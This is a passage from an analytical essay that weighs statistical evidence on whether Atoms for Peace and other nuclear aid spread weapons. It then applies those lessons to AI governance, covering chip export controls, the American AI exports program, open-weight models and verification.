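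The claim that even harmless-looking aid is risky started an argument in the journal that had published it, where Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* and he replied. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) uses a much narrower definition, counting only sensitive assistance: help with designing or building weapons, significant quantities of weapon-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. It excludes reactors, scientific exchanges and uranium prospecting.

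In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle, the industrial steps from uranium mining to reprocessing, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The agency's projects are small and seem unlikely to have made a bomb much easier to build. A more plausible explanation is that governments already interested in weapons asked for that kind of help.

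Miller asks whether a country had an energy program, meaning a power reactor running or under construction, and leaves out agreements and research reactors.

These definitions put the same country in different groups. Fuhrmann counts the Cirus agreement as aid to India, while Kroenig excludes it because it supplied a reactor. Israel received sensitive assistance from France but never had an energy program, so Miller classes it as a country that pursued the bomb without one.

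### Help with bomb material and design

Kroenig's data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. By his count, twelve received sensitive assistance, and three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25%, acquired nuclear weapons in that period. Six of the other 144, or about 4%, did.

Kroenig then used a hazard model to estimate how much sensitive assistance changed a country's risk of getting the bomb in any one year, allowing for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons program at some point, it raised the risk a little more than fourfold.

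The estimates are very uncertain because so few countries ever got the bomb. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of sensitive assistance of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries, and 1.1 to 17 times for those with programs. But the result held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. An industrial base large enough to make steel and generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had a much larger effect, about thirty times.

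His list of recipients is open to question at several points:

- Brazil is on it for the West German plants, which came to little.
- Pakistan is on it from 1974, the year of the French contract that France later cancelled. China's help mattered far more. Between 1981 and 1986, by Kroenig's account, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design.
- India is missing, despite American help with the plans for its reprocessing plant.

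Counting India as a recipient would strengthen his finding. Four of 13 recipients would then have acquired weapons, compared with five of 143 other countries, making the recipients' rate almost nine times as high instead of six times.

### Power reactors and a handful of cases

Miller distinguishes three ways an energy program might help a country get the bomb. It could provide the means, a motive (if nuclear officials lobby for a weapons program) or political cover. If only cover mattered, energy programs would not lead more countries to try for a bomb, but more of those that tried would succeed.

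His main data set has one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and he calculated how often a weapons program began. Critics could object that his own raw figures contradict his title. That is true for one of his two measures:

| Measure | Yearly chance of starting a program | Starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 14 |
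| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 11 |

The last column is calculated from his rates and totals. By the wider measure, countries with energy programs started weapons programs two and a half times as often as other countries. By the narrower measure, they did so less often, but that result depends on a single case, evidently Argentina, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

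The wider measure shows how fragile such results are. Countries with energy programs account for 780 of the 6,198 entries, or 12.6%. If energy programs made no difference, one would expect about this many of the 15 weapons programs to have begun in those countries:

15 × 780 ÷ 6,198 ≈ 1.9

The actual number was four. The binomial formula gives the probability of getting four or more by chance, and the calculation can be repeated with one country removed or added.

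| Cases counted | Starts in countries with energy programs | Expected by chance | Probability of that many or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran left out | 3 of 14 | 1.8 | 25% |
| As published | 4 of 15 | 1.9 | 11% |
| One more start | 5 of 16 | 2.0 | 4% |

Social scientists usually call a result significant when the probability is below 5%, so one country is enough to turn an unremarkable difference into a significant one. The count could reasonably go down or up by one. Iran had stopped building its Bushehr reactors when it began weapons work during its war with Iraq, so it hardly had an energy program at the time. But Miller elsewhere names five countries whose energy programs came before their weapons programs (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), one more than his rates imply. The difference probably comes from how he dated the cases, since he matched each weapons program's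 start with the reactors the country had the year before.

Miller also ran nine regression models that controlled for other differences between countries. In seven, countries with energy programs had slightly lower odds of starting a weapons program, and the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. On the wider measure, the odds were 1.4 times as high with an energy program once he controlled for wealth and industry. In the same model, industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

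He concedes that the tests have limited statistical power but concludes that the total effect is near zero. His data rule out the idea that power reactors usually lead to bombs, but not a modest increase of, say, 40%, which would matter to a government deciding whether to sell a reactor.

Miller's figures for success are just as sensitive. Of the countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy program got them, against three of the eight without one. He counted North Korea among those without a program because a foreign consortium never finished the power station it began there in 2002. Moving North Korea to the other group changes the success rates to 50% with a program and 29% without.

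Miller's comparison has a more basic limit as a test of Atoms for Peace because it sets assisted countries that had power stations against other countries, many of which had also received aid. The eight countries that pursued weapons without an energy program were Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Syria. All of them obtained a research reactor from abroad, though in some cases only after the weapons program began. The comparison therefore provides evidence about nuclear electricity but little about the program that sent research reactors and training to dozens of countries.

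Studies have found more than thirty significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, according to work by Mark Bell that Miller cites. With only 17 weapons programs begun since 1954, some of those findings must be due to chance. Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested the factors systematically and found that few held up.

### Which came first, the aid or the ambition

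A link between aid and weapons could also arise because governments that want a bomb seek aid. All three of Kroenig's successful recipients fit this pattern. Before they got sensitive help, the leaders of China and Pakistan had already decided to build a bomb, and Israel's leaders were looking for a way to build one.

Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching each entry for a recipient with one for a country that had received no sensitive assistance but was similar in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other respects. In the matched data, assistance made the risk more than 13 times as high. But matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and nobody has a yearly measure of how much a government secretly wants a bomb. His estimate for the 18 countries with weapons programs deals with this problem better, because all of them had shown that they wanted one. That estimate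 is also his smallest. This suggests that sensitive assistance helped governments that had already decided to seek a bomb, which should still concern suppliers.

Civilian aid poses a harder problem because it often came before any decision to seek weapons. Pakistan had trained hundreds of people abroad by 1972, and Canada supplied the Cirus reactor long before India's government approved work on an explosive. Those cases support Fuhrmann. The Iraqi case supports his critics, since Iraq's leaders had begun thinking about weapons by 1971, before they bought the French reactor.

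Selection may also hide a real effect if the United States kept power reactors away from the most dangerous governments, because the countries that got them would then be unusually low-risk. Miller finds only two clear attempts to block reactors, against Libya and Iran, and only the one against Libya succeeded. Both governments had already started weapons programs. He also checks whether countries with energy programs were generally more exposed to outside pressure. They traded less and were less likely to receive American aid, which suggests they were not, but they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally.

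### How aid can hold a program back

Some scholars, including Alexander Montgomery in his chapter *Stop Helping Me*, argue that foreign help can slow a weapons program. His earlier work explains that running a centrifuge plant depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Engineers who receive finished machines may never acquire it. Libya, for example, had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design but still had no working enrichment plant by 2003.

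Kroenig answers that a supplier can send people along with the machines, and reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully operational. Montgomery's argument therefore applies best to buyers who get equipment without experienced staff.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans puts more weight on how governments manage their scientists. He argues that foreign cooperation weakened Yugoslavia's weapons effort by giving its best researchers contacts abroad and a way to leave. This is only one country, and the same kind of training helped Pakistan, whose scientists mostly went home. The effect of training on a weapons program may depend largely on whether the country can keep the people it trains.

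Miller argues that an energy program makes a bomb easier to build but also restrains a country politically, by bringing closer scrutiny and making sanctions more painful.

For scrutiny, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. His percentages work out to 27 assessments of countries with energy programs and 33 of countries without:

| American assessment | With an energy program | Without |
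| --- | --- | --- |
| Underestimated the weapons program | 4 (15%) | 17 (52%) |
| Overestimated it | 13 (48%) | 5 (15%) |
| Got it right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |

Analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with energy programs, but they were much more suspicious of them. Suspicion may be enough for Miller's argument, since a government that overestimates a threat will still act on it. The CIA underestimated Iraq. In 1983 it saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there and thought progress depended on buying a large foreign reactor, while Iraq was already secretly working on enrichment. The 60 assessments are not a random sample, though, because the government chose which ones to release, and several concern the same country.

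Sanctions followed the same pattern. Countries that pursued nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a nuclear energy program and in 9% if they did not. The difference remained after Miller controlled for relations with Washington and for the stricter laws passed after 1976.

Dependence on American suppliers helped turn Sweden's nuclear power program into a reason not to build a bomb. Sweden began the program in the late 1940s, partly to produce plutonium for a bomb as a by-product of electricity. But its heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have gone against the spirit of the agreement. A reprocessing plant would not have paid for itself until about 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and American enriched uranium were cheaper. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage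 such choices, and required inspections in return.

Taiwanese officials who met in 1977 to discuss American demands mostly argued for giving in, because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Miller adds South Korea and Japan but admits that all four are easy cases, since each was an ally or friend of the United States. Taiwan also resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s.

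France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programs. France faced no sanctions. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it needed their cooperation. South African leaders assumed that sanctions on their country would continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb.

Miller's second restraint therefore depends on suppliers being willing to punish, and it may be weakening. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* expects sanctions to lose force as countries find ways around them and American financial dominance erodes. It also predicts that American rivalry with Russia and China will hinder cooperation against proliferation. Russia and China now build most of the world's new reactors, so the fuel and parts that a buyer would fear losing increasingly come from them.

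### Weiss and Lavoy on the net effect

Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped draft the 1978 export law, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 that Atoms for Peace had accelerated proliferation by helping some countries develop more advanced arsenals than they otherwise would have. Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association the same year, agreed that some recipients had misused the aid, but he credited the program with the IAEA, safeguards and a widely shared expectation that countries would not build the bomb.

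Weiss and Lavoy are partly answering different questions. Weiss judges the results in the countries that built weapons, and India strongly supports his case because foreign aid probably helped it get plutonium several years sooner. Lavoy judges the whole system, including the countries that accepted inspection and did not go on to build weapons.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons sides with Lavoy in *Supply to Deny* (2020), arguing that nuclear assistance benefited nonproliferation because the offer of technology helped the United States draw other countries into the system of treaties and inspections. Individual agreements partly support her argument. Israel accepted inspection at Soreq and India at Tarapur in return for American supplies, but both made their bomb material at other sites.

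Lavoy's argument also requires that no comparable inspection system would have existed without Eisenhower's program, which is uncertain. The United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons after China's test in 1964, and they could have sponsored a treaty without having exported reactors first. Such a treaty might have attracted fewer members, though, since the promise of civilian technology was one of the main benefits of joining for countries without nuclear weapons.

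A better statistical test would need to compare records of what suppliers delivered, and when, with evidence of when each government first wanted a bomb. Keeley's 2024 list has more than twice as many agreements as Fuhrmann's, but only ten countries have built the bomb, so even a longer list leaves few cases to study.

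## Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT chatbot, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that such references are common in the debate about AI. Many of them concern inspection, but a smaller group of writers has returned to Eisenhower's idea that a country leading in a dangerous technology can share its benefits in return for limits on its harmful uses.

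### Chips for Peace and related proposals

O'Keefe (2024) draws on that idea most directly in *Chips for Peace*. He proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states committed to regulating the most capable ("frontier") AI systems at home, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping high-risk systems away from states outside the group.

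The plan depends on control over chips. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A state that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier hardware and software, much as Turkey would have lost its reactor fuel if its agreement for cooperation had lapsed.

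Eisenhower's speech contains nothing like the first commitment, and India later complained that inspection left the great powers free of controls. O'Keefe's plan, by contrast, would start with the suppliers.

For the second commitment, he suggests letting recipients choose from a menu that includes cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. He wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, partly because some poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid programs fell short and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But he warns that a state must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the shared assets. He writes that benefits must be both "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". India's use of the Cirus reactor for its 1974 test shows what can happen when aid empowers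 the recipient but isn't robust to defection.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including O'Keefe's. These works cover the early control plans of the 1940s, military strategy, international institutions and the safety of nuclear power stations. In blog posts about Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author credit the program with helping to create the IAEA but conclude that it sped up the spread of weapons in some cases. They doubt that the program's central bargain would work for AI.

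Other proposals for AI benefit-sharing rely less on the nuclear precedent. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. This is close to the bargain in the NPT, with economic redistribution added. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes its models from trade and climate treaties instead, and calls for controlled flows of computing power and algorithms to developing countries.

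*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between supporters' motives of economic development, national self-determination and geopolitical advantage. A government that wants self-determination will ask for chips and training so that it can build its own systems, while a supplier seeking influence will prefer to sell access to systems it controls. Eisenhower's officials faced the same difference in aims when countries that wanted power stations received research reactors.

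### American AI exports since 2025

The United States has meanwhile been exporting AI without any such treaty. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers of access to chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India and Poland better, and use chips as leverage with countries that had not taken sides between Washington and Beijing.

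Trump instead signed an order in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad, and the government launched an export program that October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Department of Commerce Announces American AI Exports Program Implementation* (2025). Groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government gives approved groups diplomatic help, faster reviews of export licences and better access to federal credit. By July 2026 it had received 78 proposals, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026). On 16 November it approved the first 33 groups, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The government now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) and has renamed the program to match.

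According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the government presumes that a package meets the program's American-content test if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, is of American origin. Applicants must name a target market and its foreign competitors, and their case is stronger if American help could win customers who might otherwise buy from China. The government also considers how buyers will use the technology and how secure it will be. None of the listed criteria requires the buyer's government to regulate AI, so the program offers O'Keefe's second commitment on commercial terms without the first.

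The day before it approved the export groups, the Commerce Department released a rule that, according to its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), is meant to stop customers from evading restrictions by using American chips remotely in third countries. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

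Exporters now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. According to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk that buyers there will divert chips "higher-than-normal". Like the nuclear export policy of March 1955, the American approach tries to promote exports while preventing diversion. But a country that accepted a reactor in 1955 signed an agreement between governments, whereas most AI customers sign a contract with a company.

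### What a supplier can do after sharing

Suppliers can share AI in three main ways, which leave them with very different amounts of control.

| Form of sharing | What the recipient holds | What the supplier can do later | Closest nuclear arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | The model's answers | Monitor use, refuse requests, end access | Leased fuel |
| Exported chips | The hardware | Withhold new chips and support, inspect if the contract allows | Sold reactor |
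| Open-weight model | The model itself | Release a better version, but not recall the old one | Published chemistry |

With hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the supplier can decide who uses it, for what and how much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments regulate this access as well as the sale of chips. Leasing reactor fuel gave the American government similar control, but that control took longer to use because the government still had to get the old fuel back, while a company can end hosted access within minutes.

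Customers who use an AI model remotely get its answers without the means of producing them, much as Article V of the NPT promised countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without the explosives. Capabilities can still spread, mainly through distillation, in which customers train their own models on the answers. The main objection is dependence on the supplier, which Clare and colleagues list among the challenges for countries that want to build their own AI industry. Iran similarly cited unreliable foreign supply as a reason to enrich its own uranium.

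An exported AI chip is like an exported reactor because the buyer has it on its own territory and can use it for many purposes. The supplier's influence comes from future sales, since chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. But a server is much easier to smuggle than a reactor, and its owner can rent it to someone on another continent, which is why the United States now restricts remote use.

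Chips could also enforce some conditions themselves. CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones already use hardware to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses it to check remotely whether chips in its data centres are intact. O'Keefe calls the use of such mechanisms to prevent dangerous AI work speculative. If they proved reliable, chip suppliers would have a means of control that the builders of the Cirus reactor lacked when it was used to produce plutonium for weapons.

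### Open-weight models

Training an AI model sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The nearest nuclear precedent is the reprocessing chemistry that American scientists published at Geneva in 1955, though the comparison understates what a recipient gets. India still had to build a plant and find plutonium to put through it. An open-weight model is a finished product that needs only computers. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each takes 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

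1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 chips

Two standard servers with eight chips each would therefore hold the model. Their 16 chips are about a fiftieth of the number at which the new American rule requires a licence. The rule can slow the training of new models, but it does little to limit the use of published ones.

Published chemistry also left out tacit knowledge. O'Keefe worries that future models could supply some of it by helping an attacker solve problems as they come up. Releasing the weights of such a model would be closer to sending an experienced adviser along with the chemistry paper, as the Soviet Union did in China.

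One argument for open release is that it gives recipients independence. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy of a model can adapt it to a local language, keep its data at home and keep using the model if relations with the supplier break down. Open models also spread without a treaty. Clare and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries, and mention that the market might make organised benefit-sharing unnecessary.

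The case against open release is that developers lose control of their models. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to answer requests its developer taught it to refuse, and no company can see what the model's users ask. Open release also weakens the kind of bargain behind Atoms for Peace. India accepted inspection at Tarapur because it wanted an American power station it could not otherwise get. A government that can download a good model for free has less reason to accept conditions on hosted access.

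A supplier gains less by keeping its models closed when others quickly release equivalents. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the gap at four to eight months. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by a group of experts in February 2026, put it at less than a year. These estimates rely mainly on standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of open models if their developers train specifically for the tests.

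Refusing foreign help would probably have delayed India's plutonium by three to seven years, but withholding an AI model seems to delay others by only months. That short delay favours open release when equivalent models are already available, since one more adds little danger. It is a weaker argument for releasing the most capable model of the day, because withholding it for even a few months would give defenders time to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The delay could also grow if the companies that publish the strongest models stopped doing so.

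### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some critics reject the comparison altogether, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) did soon after Altman's testimony. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. And its military value grows gradually, while even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They prefer bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that set standards for widely available technologies.

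Their strongest point is about uses, and O'Keefe concedes it. A country denied highly enriched uranium lost little that its civilian economy needed, while a country denied AI chips might fall behind in medicine, industry and administration. Denial therefore does more harm than it did in the nuclear case, but a supplier also has more to offer. Eisenhower's program promised electricity but mostly delivered research reactors, whereas a hosted AI model is useful the day a customer gets access.

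Access to AI may still not be enough. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that poorer countries would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses able to use the technology. Similarly, some recipients of American research reactors did not know what to do with them.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about inputs is weaker because it overstates suppliers' control of nuclear material, which did not stop North Korea and Pakistan from building bombs. According to O'Keefe's figures, AI chip production is more concentrated today than the reactor market was by the 1970s. But Horowitz and Kahn also cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese companies to catch up. If they are right, the concentration gives suppliers a few years of influence.

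Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. She found in her review that scholars used nuclear history to describe rivalry more precisely, to identify approaches that would fail with AI, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. The second use depends on the differences, because they explain why an arrangement that worked for uranium would fail for software.

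This is a good defence of studying Atoms for Peace, but it does not justify copying it. Hatz chose works that explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear field, so it is unsurprising that she found most of them useful. Horowitz and Kahn's practical complaint also remains, that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more promising rules.

### No equivalent of weapon-grade material

Nuclear suppliers could write limits into contracts because enrichment is measurable. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, which makes it hard to say what a recipient should give up in exchange for access. The same model can help a student with biology and an attacker with a pathogen.

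Röhrlich replies that the line between peaceful and military nuclear uses was never as clear as people now assume. Most crises over the spread of weapons, she writes, centered on conflicting views of where the line was. India called its 1974 device peaceful, and Iran said it needed 20% uranium for a research reactor. Governments had to negotiate the limits and adopted those that enough states would accept, but they at least had physical quantities to negotiate over.

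Computing power is the nearest substitute, and the American limit of about 750 chips works rather like the IAEA's "significant quantity". One way to judge the limit is to ask how long 750 chips would need to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Outside researchers estimate that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and if training uses 40% of that capacity:

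2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about two years

Even a limit on chips that looks strict becomes looser each year as training methods improve, unless the government lowers it. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is as significant today as it was decades ago. Epoch AI's researchers found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that pace had continued for the four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4, a developer would need only a sixty-fourth as much computing power to match it, and 750 chips could do the work in about 12 days.

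Hatz and her co-author suggest limiting what a model can do, and favour if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a specific capability. Development continues until tests show the model has crossed an agreed threshold. This avoids the problem of improving methods, but it depends on tests that can find dangerous abilities and on governments agreeing which abilities count. The precautions also come too late for an open-weight model if users discover or add the ability after release.

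### Weak verification

Nuclear inspectors can count fuel elements and notice when one is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of files would show nothing missing. Hatz's review finds that many scholars therefore turn to chips, which inspectors can count. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find hidden ones, and one of the works she covers, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that releasing a model's weights can undermine controls on hardware.

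Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five international security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons while a member. The researchers also found that the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency help members with peaceful technology as an incentive to join, which supports O'Keefe's pairing of benefits with controls.

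Hatz also cites a study of arms control by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the problem could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop inspection methods early. O'Keefe is less sure, and says nobody knows whether states would accept the burden. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and inspectors still missed Iraq's secret program in the 1980s. An AI agreement made today might have to cover much more capable systems within a few years, so its inspection methods could not take decades to develop.

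### Private suppliers and their rivals

The American government owned the uranium it leased abroad under Atoms for Peace, but private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres. Horowitz and Kahn note that these companies have a commercial interest in making their models widely available.

O'Keefe's plan works best if states regulate their AI companies in good faith, and he worries that they will be lenient with "national champions". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was preparing to give that title to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is awkward for a government to help companies win foreign customers and also tell them which customers to refuse. By Senator Gore's account, the Atomic Energy Commission had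 the same difficulty with requests for research reactors.

Competition with China makes the conflict acute. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government wanted American chips to be "already there and already around the world" by the time China can supply its own, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*. Eisenhower's officials made a similar argument about Soviet reactors. It is a good argument for exporting early, but competition between suppliers also gives buyers a way to resist conditions, as Brazil did by turning to West Germany in 1975.

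Nuclear suppliers could compete by relaxing inspection terms, but they still wanted a contract and some promise of peaceful use. A company that publishes an open-weight model asks its users for almost nothing. If Chinese developers release strong models for free, American suppliers cannot compete by relaxing their terms slightly, and they may decide to publish comparable models themselves.

Rivals can still agree on some limits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the superpowers competed for reactor customers while signing arms control agreements, and they jointly sponsored the NPT in 1968. By then both had learned from China's bomb that a recipient could become a danger to its supplier. But Hatz and her co-author worry that restricting chips could deepen the division between blocs and possibly provoke an AI arms race. The restrictions mainly target China, and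 any limit on open-weight models would need China's agreement as well as that of the United States.
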